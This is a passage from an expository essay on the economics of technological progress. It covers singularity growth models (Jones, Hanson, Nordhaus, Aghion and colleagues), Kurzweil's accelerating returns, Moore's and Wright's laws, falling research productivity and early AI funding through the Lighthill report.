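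Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda tested this answer in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023) by comparing English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in counties that began with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill, and nearness to coal explained little of the growth. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that expensive labour drove mechanisation. However, Allen's argument compares Britain with other countries, and wages even in a low-wage English county might have been higher than in France.

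A study of France supports the same conclusion. In *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer measured how many people in each town followed science and technology by counting subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment reference work. Towns with more subscribers grew faster once industrialisation had begun, but not before. Ordinary literacy made no such difference.

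On balance, knowledge and skill explain the timing of the burst of invention better than prices do, since no sudden change in prices matches it. Prices explain more about which machines firms bought and where. The steam engine needed both, because physics made it possible to build and cheap coal made it worth paying to run the wasteful early models, on which engineers learned to make better ones.

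### Models with feedback

By the 1980s most scholars of innovation had given up both one-way accounts, partly because of criticism like Mowery and Rosenberg's. The Open University's *Third-generation innovation* describes the models that replaced them, in which research, design, production and marketing remain separate stages but information passes between them in both directions.

The best known is the "chain-linked" model that Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg set out in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). Its central chain begins with a possible market and a design, and continues through testing, redesign and production to sales. Science runs alongside the whole chain instead of standing at the start. A potter who wants a hotter kiln first tries what potters already know. If that fails, the potter asks an expert or looks in a book. The potter needs new research only if nobody has the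 answer. Customers' complaints lead to redesign, and new instruments from industry help scientists make further discoveries.

This model describes both the missile engineers in Hindsight and the long scientific histories in TRACES well, but it is so flexible that almost any history would fit it. The arrows in its diagram have no numbers, so a government cannot use it to work out whether an extra billion dollars would do more for technology as a research grant or as an order for finished products.

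The strength of each response, which Kline and Rosenberg's diagram does not show, also determines whether the loop between investment and technology speeds up or dies away. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in technology attracts 0.5 per cent more investment, and that 1 per cent more investment improves technology by 0.5 per cent. An initial improvement of 1 per cent then leads to a further 0.25 per cent, then about 0.06 per cent, and the total never passes 1.34 per cent. If both responses were 1.2 per cent instead, the second improvement would be 1.44 per cent, the third about 2.07 per cent, and each later one larger still.

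## When growth models produce a singularity

Economists who study long-run growth quantify the links that Kline and Rosenberg drew only as arrows. Their models differ mainly in where new technology comes from. In most of the models, growth is steady or fades away, but in a few it becomes infinite on a date that can be calculated.

### From Solow to Aghion and Howitt

In Robert Solow's 1956 model, technology comes from outside the economy. Output depends on technology, labour and capital (machines and buildings), and people invest a fixed share of what they produce. If the elasticity of output with respect to capital is one third, a common estimate, a town of potters that wants to double its output by adding only kilns needs eight times as many. Eight times as many kilns then wear out each year, but the town has only twice the output to replace them with. Eventually all its investment goes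 on replacements and growth stops.

Continued improvements in technology prevent this. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent a year in the long run, because the extra output also pays for more kilns. That investment adds the extra half a percentage point, but only while technology keeps improving. Saving more would make the potters richer, but it wouldn't permanently raise their growth rate.

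Solow did not explain why technology improves. Social Science Space (2025) notes that one could argue the improvement comes from scientists who care less about money than other people do, in which case governments could do little to speed it up. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) made invention part of the economic model. In his model, firms hire researchers because a patent on a new product lets them charge more than it costs to make. Romer also stressed that ideas differ from kilns because every potter can use the same flue design at once, so somebody has to pay for the design only once.

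In *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt modelled firms that improve existing products. As in Acemoglu and Linn's later model of drugs, a firm's profit lasts only until a rival makes a better version, so firms that expect to lose their lead quickly have less reason to do research.

The 2025 Nobel prize in economics honoured both the knowledge account and the profit account. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), half went to Mokyr for his work on how knowledge sustains progress, and Aghion and Howitt shared the other half for their theory of creative destruction. Mokyr explains why progress continued after the Industrial Revolution instead of fading as it had before, while Aghion and Howitt explain how much firms innovate when they can profit from it.

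### Jones's equation

In Romer's model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had multiplied since the 1950s and growth had not sped up. He proposed a more general ideas production function, an equation for the rate at which researchers produce new ideas:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to L, and it is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

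The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of L^λ ÷ A^β. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as technology advances because the easy ones are found first, so growth slows unless more people do research. In Romer's model, β is zero. If β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier.

The table shows the level of technology when the number of researchers stays constant and growth starts at 3 per cent a year.

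| Years | Ideas get harder to find (β = 0.5) | No change (β = 0) | Ideas get easier to find (β = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 66 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

The last column follows the equation dA/dt = 0.03·A^1.5, so 1 ÷ √A falls by a constant 0.015 a year. It starts at 1 and reaches zero after about 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015), when A becomes infinite.

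When ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs ever more researchers. Technology grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of the research workforce. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, growth of 3 per cent a year requires 1.5 per cent more researchers every year. If β is 2, it requires 6 per cent more every year, which multiplies the workforce more than thirtyfold in 60 years. Economists have measured falling research productivity in semiconductors and many other fields, which points to a positive β.

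This limits what extra research spending can do. With β at 2, a country that permanently doubled its researchers would double its growth rate at first. The extra growth would then fade, leaving technology about 41 per cent better than it would otherwise have been.

A singularity is still possible when β is positive, because better technology can increase research effort. If β is 0.5 but research effort grows in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.03 · A · A^0.5, which is 0.03 · A^1.5 again, so the first column of the table would match the last.

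A feedback loop like this seems to have operated for much of history, when better farming fed more people and some of them became inventors. The loop weakened once richer parents began to have fewer children.

### Hanson and the worst investment

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked what a technology would have to do to make growth explode. He imagined all the world's possible investment projects ranked from best to worst. Technology determines how good the projects are, and people's patience determines how far down the ranking they will invest.

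Very good projects add less to growth than one might expect, because nobody owns the right to start them. Firms race to be first, spending more and starting earlier until the expected return is ordinary. Hanson's example is the contest to supply the dominant personal computer operating system, which Microsoft won. A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may therefore leave growth unchanged. To make growth explode, a technology has to raise the return on the worst investment still expected to be worth making.

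Hanson estimated that in 1995 about 34 per cent of the world's capital went into making more capital, the worst project returned 10 per cent a year, and consumption per person grew by 2 per cent. His equations imply that growth of 13 per cent would require the worst project to return 32 per cent, with 45 per cent of capital reinvested. Growth of 77 per cent would require a return of 160 per cent. Returns must rise with growth because people who expect to be much richer soon would rather spend now. The exact figures depend on Hanson's assumption, which he called somewhat arbitrary, that investors receive half the benefit of their projects.

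Few technologies are broad enough to greatly speed up growth across the economy. Hanson noted that even nearly free electricity generation would have only a minor effect at first, since most of what consumers pay is for delivery. He thought the combined effect of all new technologies might bring fast growth in about a century and a half. He later argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that machines able to replace human labour could bring fast growth sooner, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

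Technology is the deciding factor in this account, because investors' patience hardly changes and they fund any project with high enough returns. But Hanson takes the list of projects as given. Somebody had to pay for the research that made those projects possible, and his model doesn't separate that spending from other spending.

### Nordhaus's model and six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) described a route to explosive growth that depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, and their spending on it rises by 19 per cent relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.75, they use only 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 16 per cent. Falling computing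 prices therefore increase computing's share of the economy only when the elasticity is above 1.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers stays constant, and capital improves by 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, growth is too high to fit on his chart. People can turn output into more machines but not into more workers, so the limit that stopped growth in Solow's town disappears as machines do more of the work. Wages also rise faster and faster, although workers' share of income falls towards zero.

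Hanson observed in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, that growth accelerates in this model "even though the rate of innovation never changes". The acceleration comes from investment in machines that replace labour. But without the steady 10 per cent improvement, reinvestment would produce constant growth at best.

Nordhaus then looked for six signs of this process in American data. He defined the singularity as the point where growth passes 20 per cent a year, which in his simulation happens when capital receives about 80 per cent of income.

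| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: slower since 1970 |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive: 80 per cent around 2100 |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative: slight fall |
| Rising share of information technology in capital | Positive: more than a century away |
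| Fast productivity growth that official statistics miss | Negative: no broad sign of it |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson, commenting on the 2015 draft, which used slightly different tests, criticised the model itself because four of its six predictions had the wrong sign. He added that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below 1, where the mechanism does not work. He still praised Nordhaus for setting a good standard and asked for a simple model that fitted the data better. His criticism also weakens Nordhaus's dates, because a model that fails most of its tests is a poor guide to when growth would take off.

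American figures for 2026 update two of the tests. In the third quarter, output per hour outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average productivity growth at 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. This is a single increase in the growth rate, whereas Nordhaus's model predicts continuing acceleration.

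The capital share has moved more. Workers in the same sector received 53.0 per cent of output, down from the 53.8 per cent the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for the end of 2025 and the lowest share since records began in 1947. Nordhaus counted everything else as capital's share, so by his measure capital received 47 per cent. For the whole economy, Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of income, with 2026 on course to be the first year below half since 1929.

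One year's data cannot settle either test. If capital's share keeps rising at the 0.47 points a year that Nordhaus projected, it will reach 80 per cent in about 70 years. At the pace of the first three quarters of 2026, it would take about 30. Booms, recessions and later revisions affect these figures, and weaker unions or less competition can raise capital's share even without automation.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* compares recent figures with the normal variation before 2020. In July 2026 it rated the capital share as strong evidence of a transformation and productivity growth as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. The Lab left out Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because that ratio might eventually fall if each machine produced more and more.

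### When machines do the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite on any given date, while in a Type II explosion output becomes infinite in finite time. Nordhaus's simulation is Type I, and the 67-year example is Type II.

Automating the production of goods is enough to produce a Type I singularity. Suppose machines do all the work, each dollar of machinery initially makes 35 cents of goods a year, people invest a fifth of output, 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, and technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Output grows by 4 per cent a year at first. After about 35 years, when technology has doubled, output grows by 11 per cent a year, and after another doubling it grows by 25 per cent.

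Automating research can produce Type II. Capital, K, replaces researchers in Jones's equation:

dA/dt = K · A^(1−β)

Better technology raises output, people invest part of the output in more machines, and the machines do more research. Aghion and colleagues show that technology becomes infinite in finite time if β is below 1, even when people still make all the goods. Capital lags behind technology because machines take time to build, but the lag is too small to prevent the explosion. By 2026, economists were building the same feedback into models of AI research.

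Both investment and innovation are necessary here. If β is 0.5 and people stop adding machines, technology follows the first column of the earlier table and growth fades. If people keep investing, growth is exponential when β is 1 and slows down when β is higher. Nordhaus's capital-share test might not detect this kind of explosion in advance, because workers could still be earning all the income from making goods while machines did the research.

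A singularity may not even require full automation. Suppose cheap machines can partly make up for a shortage of people in the remaining tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and output rises in proportion to technology. The condition for a Type II explosion is then:

(1 ÷ share of goods tasks that people do) × (share of research tasks that machines do ÷ β) > 1

The first bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when capital rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if the product of the two is more than 1. With β at 2, the product is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 when half of all tasks are automated, which is too low for an explosion, and 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 when three-quarters are, which is high enough. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the published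 proof of this result and supplied a correct one.

Aghion and colleagues think it more realistic that tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. A laboratory can then advance only as fast as people complete the tasks that machines can't do, however many machines it has. Automation still helps because it frees researchers for the remaining work. If 100 researchers share 100 tasks and machines take over half the tasks, each remaining task has two researchers. When machines take over half of the rest, each has four. If machines keep taking over the remaining tasks at a constant rate, technology grows faster than it would without automation, but its growth rate stays steady. Human work stops limiting progress only when machines can do every task.

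Even full automation might not produce a singularity. Ideas may get harder to find because few good ones are left, which would hold back machines as well as people. Aghion and colleagues compare AI to a better fisherman, who still can't change what is in the pond. They add that AI might overcome a different obstacle, which is that researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new.

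Some essential inputs may also be hard to improve. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency. If half the cost of a product is computing and half is electricity, and neither can replace the other, free computing only halves the cost. Economic growth did not accelerate during those decades, which suggests that such bottlenecks exist.

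The profit motive can also stop a growth explosion. Aghion and colleagues describe innovations that take two steps, one by machines and one by human researchers. If machines make the first step almost instant, the next innovation replaces each one before its owner has earned anything from it. Firms then stop paying for the human step, and growth tapers off. As long as research still needs people, very fast progress might therefore depend on funding from governments or others who don't expect a profit.

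## Moore's law and Kurzweil's claim that progress propels itself

In the growth models, someone has to keep paying for machines or researchers. Many readers take Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns to mean that technology instead improves itself, regardless of who pays. Computing is his main example, and it has good enough records of prices, research budgets and output to test the idea.

### The law of accelerating returns

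*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technology evolves much as living things do, because people use the tools of one generation to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers. Fifty years later, by Kurzweil's account, designers chose a few general features and computers worked out twelve levels of detail below them.

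A technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Kurzweil calls such a technology a paradigm, and argues that a new paradigm takes over when the old one reaches its limits. He counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, which are chips with many transistors on one piece of silicon. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he recalls that engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller without losing the vacuum, and then moved to transistors. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by about 2020 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

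On Kurzweil's chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, the speed that a dollar could buy grew at an increasing rate. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

### Spending in Kurzweil's equations

The essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W. He also assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use computers to design computers. Together these give:

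dW/dt = c · W

where c is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. It doesn't require growing budgets, though somebody still has to keep buying computers.

To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds N, the amount spent on computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially too:

dW/dt = c · N · W

The growth rate is now c · N, so it rises in proportion to spending. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every two years and spending doubles every ten, the doubling time falls to one year by year ten and to six months by year twenty. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth. His 2001 solution is wrong because its growth rate rises only linearly, but he gives the correct one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In that appendix, he attributes the second exponential to growing resources.

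In this version of the law, knowledge alone produces steady doubling, and growing spending makes the doubling accelerate. In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives a double exponential without growth in spending, from a network effect that makes knowledge more productive as it accumulates. He supports the network effect with an argument about the internet's value to its users, but does not measure the effect in computer design.

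Kurzweil's own data suggest that spending accelerates progress much less than the equation implies. In the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the century. According to the equation, spending on computing should also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2 per cent a year, but it actually rose from almost nothing to about a trillion dollars a year. The most likely explanation is that improvements became harder to find, which Kurzweil's model leaves out.

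### Competition and profit in Kurzweil's account

Kurzweil argues that business supplies the motive for technological progress. He writes in the 2001 essay that "the primary force driving technology is economic imperative" and that people would have to repeal capitalism to stop that progress. In *The Singularity Is Near*, as quoted in Kling's *Kurzweilomics* (2005), he calls the law of accelerating returns "fundamentally an economic theory".

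Kurzweil's evidence includes his own speech-recognition company. Each slightly better version of its software sold more than the one before. The company could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the current version's price, and could not give away the version before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed close in quality, and some firms that fell behind went out of business. A firm in that position has to keep improving its product just to keep its income.

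In the 2009 interview, Kurzweil said that the growth of computing showed no effect from the Great Depression, either world war or the Cold War, and called it an "inexorable progression". This is in tension with his claim that profit drives the process, since a ten-year collapse in profits should then slow it. In the 2005 appendix, he argues that recessions are a weak cycle on top of the long trend, and that the economy afterwards returns to where it would have been.

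Kurzweil also expected faster computing to speed up the whole economy, which would then have more to spend on computing. In 2001 he wrote that the American economy could soon grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year without inflation. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that growth passed 3.5 per cent in only two years between 2002 and 2024, one of them 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had argued in a 2024 book that official figures miss the value of free digital products. That may be true, but free products don't bring in the revenue that would pay for more computers.

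### Did computing really improve smoothly?

The economist William Nordhaus, who later tested whether a singularity was approaching, assembled a longer record than Kurzweil's. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compared 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, with a clerk working by hand. He measured early machines by how fast they added and later ones by how fast they ran standard sets of programs, then joined the measures. The table converts his estimates of the fall in the inflation-adjusted cost of computing into ordinary percentages.

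| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The trend breaks sharply at about 1944. Before then, computing had improved perhaps tenfold, at about the same pace as the rest of the economy. Kurzweil's figure of a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 is an average of a nearly flat stretch and a sudden leap. The Depression doesn't show on his chart because there was so little progress to interrupt.

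Nordhaus warns that his figures from before 1945 are crude, and that estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Even with errors that large, his figures would still show a doubling every three years, because it would have made computing about 10,000 times better over the first forty years of the twentieth century.

The Second World War seems to have mattered a great deal to progress in computing. The American army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was designed to calculate the paths of shells. Governments were also the customers for three of the five machines that Kurzweil uses to illustrate his paradigms: the tabulators for the 1890 census, a wartime codebreaking machine and the transistor computers used in early space launches. This is good evidence that purpose and money affect the pace of progress, but most of the money wasn't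 business investment.

Demand alone had not been enough to produce rapid progress in computing. American and European offices wanted faster bookkeeping, and manufacturers made about 780,000 calculating machines in the 1910s, up from 6,700 in the 1890s, yet the cost of a calculation hardly fell. The growing market led manufacturers to make more mechanical machines, and rapid progress began only when engineers could replace gears and levers with electronics.

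The dates also fit Kurzweil's paradigms only loosely. Progress slowed slightly while transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and slowed further in the decade after the first microprocessor appeared in 1971. The acceleration after 1985 took place within one paradigm, in computers that kept the same basic design and used chips descended from that first microprocessor. New technologies kept exponential progress going, as Kurzweil says, but they didn't reliably speed it up. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing was still falling rapidly but had fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, even when they counted new types of chip and cloud computing.

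### How the industry kept Moore's law

Gordon Moore was research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965) in the magazine Electronics. He forecast the number of transistors per chip at which each transistor would be cheapest, though people remember it as a forecast of how many would fit.

Suppose that a chip costs $10 to make and package, however many components it has. With 10 components, nearly every chip works and each component costs about $1. With 50 components, more chips have faults, but if 80 per cent work, each component costs 25 cents. With 100 components and only 20 per cent of chips working, the cost goes back up to 50 cents. The number of components that makes each one cheapest is therefore somewhere in the middle, and it grows as manufacturers learn to make fewer faults.

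In his *1995 SPIE Speech*, Moore said that in 1962 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about ten components. By 1965 that number was 50. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five data points and extended it ten years, predicting 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling about every two years.

Moore thought money and effort would decide whether the industry met his forecast. He wrote that manufacturers could raise the share of working chips as high as was "economically justified" without fundamental research. His claim was about the next ten years, and his company sold chips. Engineers later did need new science, for example to print patterns smaller than the wavelength of the light they were using.

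The first large customers cared more about weight and reliability than price. Moore wrote that integrated circuits were already "almost mandatory for new military systems", and that the Apollo moon programme had shown their reliability. The guidance computers of Apollo and the Minuteman II missile used them in large numbers. In *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the economist John Tilton estimated that American military and space programmes bought all the integrated circuits made in the country in 1962 and 37 per cent in 1968. Over those six years the average price fell from $50 to $2.33, and commercial buyers became the main market. Public money therefore supported the technology when few businesses would have paid for it.

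As chips became more complicated, no firm could keep up with Moore's law alone. Each new generation needs finer lenses, purer chemicals, new testing machines and new design software at about the same time. Suppliers have to coordinate, because a lens maker who finishes two years early has no buyers and finishing two years late delays everyone else. From the early 1990s, the American industry published a shared roadmap of what each future generation would require and when, with the problems nobody yet knew how to solve marked in red. An international version followed and continued until 2016.

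The cost of a leading chip factory also rose, from a few million dollars around 1970 to about $20 billion in the early 2020s, doubling roughly every four years. Firms could pay for this only because chip sales grew as well. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips around 2000, and by 2020 only three did: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Some people conclude that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Randy Isaac, a research executive at IBM whom Kurzweil quotes, called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made the general argument in *Knowing Machines* (1996). If every firm believes that its rivals will double chip density in two years, they all invest enough to do the same, and the belief comes true. A firm that expected slower progress would spend less and lose its customers.

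Shared expectations probably explain why the pace was so regular, but they don't explain why it was so fast. Computing costs had already been falling by about a third a year for two decades before Moore wrote his article. The industry met its shared targets only when engineers could find a way to reach them. Around 2000, Intel planned for chips that would run at 10 gigahertz, but heat kept clock speeds near 4 gigahertz for the next decade.

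### How much more research each doubling needed

If Moore's law were self-propelling, a constant research effort would have been enough to sustain it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured that effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, using patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the earnings of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

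Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity, the proportional improvement per unit of research effort, therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, or by half every ten years. The rise in effort depends on which research is counted, ranging from eightfold on the narrowest measure of the whole industry to 26-fold on the broadest. The main risk is that the count missed research by small or forgotten firms in the early years, which would exaggerate the increase. It includes several companies that no longer exist for that reason.

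The finding is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's second equation, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to resources (N). Kurzweil defines N as spending on computing in general, while Bloom and colleagues count only chip research. Both grew enormously, but the growth rate of chip density never increased.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring chip progress in doublings. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. It argues that such a step would naturally take more researchers, and that needing only about 25 times as many is remarkable. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but the singularity depends on proportional growth, so doublings are the right unit for assessing it.

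The same figures can be used to estimate roughly what would have happened if the industry had kept its research at the 1971 level. Assuming that research gets harder as chips get denser, as in Jones's equation, and that researchers never duplicate each other's work, chips would have become about 1,100 times as dense by 2014, instead of about 3 million times. That is 10 doublings instead of 21 or 22, and by the end each doubling would have taken nearly eight years. On this estimate, growing budgets account for about half of the doublings, or somewhat less if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

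Research budgets grew because better chips sold, so their growth does not show that money was the original cause. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because chips are useful almost everywhere, which made even increasingly difficult improvements worth paying for.

They found the same pattern elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on treatments for cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined. For the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

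### Wright's law

Spending on production, as well as on research, can make a technology cheaper. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. Engineers have since found the same relation, now called Wright's law or the experience curve, for many other products. Costs fall because workers get quicker, managers remove wasted steps, and larger output justifies better tools.

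Under the general form of Moore's law, cost depends on the date, so the price will fall even if buyers wait. Wright's law instead ties cost to cumulative production, which means the price falls only if people keep buying.

The two are surprisingly difficult to tell apart. Suppose that output of a product grows by 40 per cent a year and that each doubling of cumulative production cuts its cost by 20 per cent. Once this growth has gone on for some time, cumulative production also grows by 40 per cent a year, so it doubles about every two years:

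| Years | Cumulative production | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $80 |
| 4 | 3,800 | $65 |
| 6 | 7,500 | $52 |
| 8 | 14,800 | $42 |

The cost falls by about 10 per cent every year, so someone who saw only the dates and prices would conclude that time was making the product cheaper. But if production growth slowed to 10 per cent a year, the fall in cost would eventually slow to about 3 per cent a year under Wright's law, whereas it would stay at 10 per cent if cost depended only on time.

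In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik compared several such laws on 62 technologies. For each point in the past, they forecast later costs using only the data available up to then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. In a summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), they report that the forecasting error typically grows by 2.5 per cent for each further year ahead.

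Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* why the two laws performed so similarly. Production of most of these technologies grew at a fairly steady exponential rate, as in the example, and in that case the two laws make the same forecast. Wright's law can do much better only when production grows unevenly. Their own tests on 51 products also gave Wright's law some advantage, because they used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

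Both laws work as descriptions, but neither has a single rate that applies to every technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that costs tend to fall exponentially in many technologies, each at its own speed. Even if progress depended only on time or only on spending, we would still need to explain why chips improve so much faster than most other products. Forecasts from either law can also underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which forecasts based on past costs and forecasts based on expert opinion both tended to underestimate how far costs would fall.

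A good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that production cuts costs, because cheaper products also sell more. Suppose that, in the example, research alone cuts the cost by 10 per cent a year, and buyers respond to each 1 per cent fall in price by buying about 3 per cent more. Sales then grow by 40 per cent a year, and the data look the same as before, although experience in the factory has contributed nothing. Lafond and colleagues note that firms with growing sales may also expect a larger market and so invest more in research. This is another form of demand-pull, and it would also produce a curve like Wright's.

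To separate these explanations, researchers need a case in which production jumps for reasons unrelated to cost. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer found one in the Second World War, when the American government ordered weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) attributes the fall in the cost of military products about equally to production experience and to a trend over time. Buying more therefore made the weapons cheaper, but roughly half the fall would have happened without the extra experience. The trend over time may include the effects of research that the government paid for. The factories were also mass-producing designs that engineers already understood, so the result is weak evidence of how much buying helps when the next large improvement needs a different technology, as it did for mechanical calculators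 before 1940.

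## AI funding and AI research up to 2012

Chipmakers' research budgets grew for decades, so computing hardware offers little evidence of what happens when funding stops. AI offers better evidence because governments and firms invested heavily in it and then withdrew their funding, while some researchers continued with very little money.

### American military money after 1956

AI got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 towards it, and firms paid the researchers they sent. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had helped propose the workshop, but business soon lost interest. An internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

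Public money was already paying for the most impressive work. Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, ran on a computer the US Air Force had funded. In 1962 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the office, considered AI a key to better military command systems but attached few conditions to his grants. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

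In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. He notes that these sums were small compared with other military spending on computing.

The money paid for programs that could plan a robot's movements or discuss a table of toy blocks, and for the training of most of the field's early researchers. The programming language Lisp, which John McCarthy began at MIT in 1958, influenced many later languages, including Java. But the researchers had almost nothing to sell, and Haigh thinks this may be the main reason AI depended so heavily on a few government sponsors.

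### The cuts of the 1970s

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) when AI grant applications were increasing and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, spent about two months on his survey. He supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but saw little reason to fund general-purpose robots meant to connect the two.

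Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion". If a program can choose among ten moves at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six moves and a trillion of twelve. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only three moves further ahead, so more money for computers would have done little for programs that searched this way.

The criticism was reasonable, but it may not have caused the cuts. The historian Jon Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council had steered the supposedly independent report, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about cost. Haigh writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from the Edinburgh laboratory. British researchers carried on, but they had no major new programme until the 1980s.

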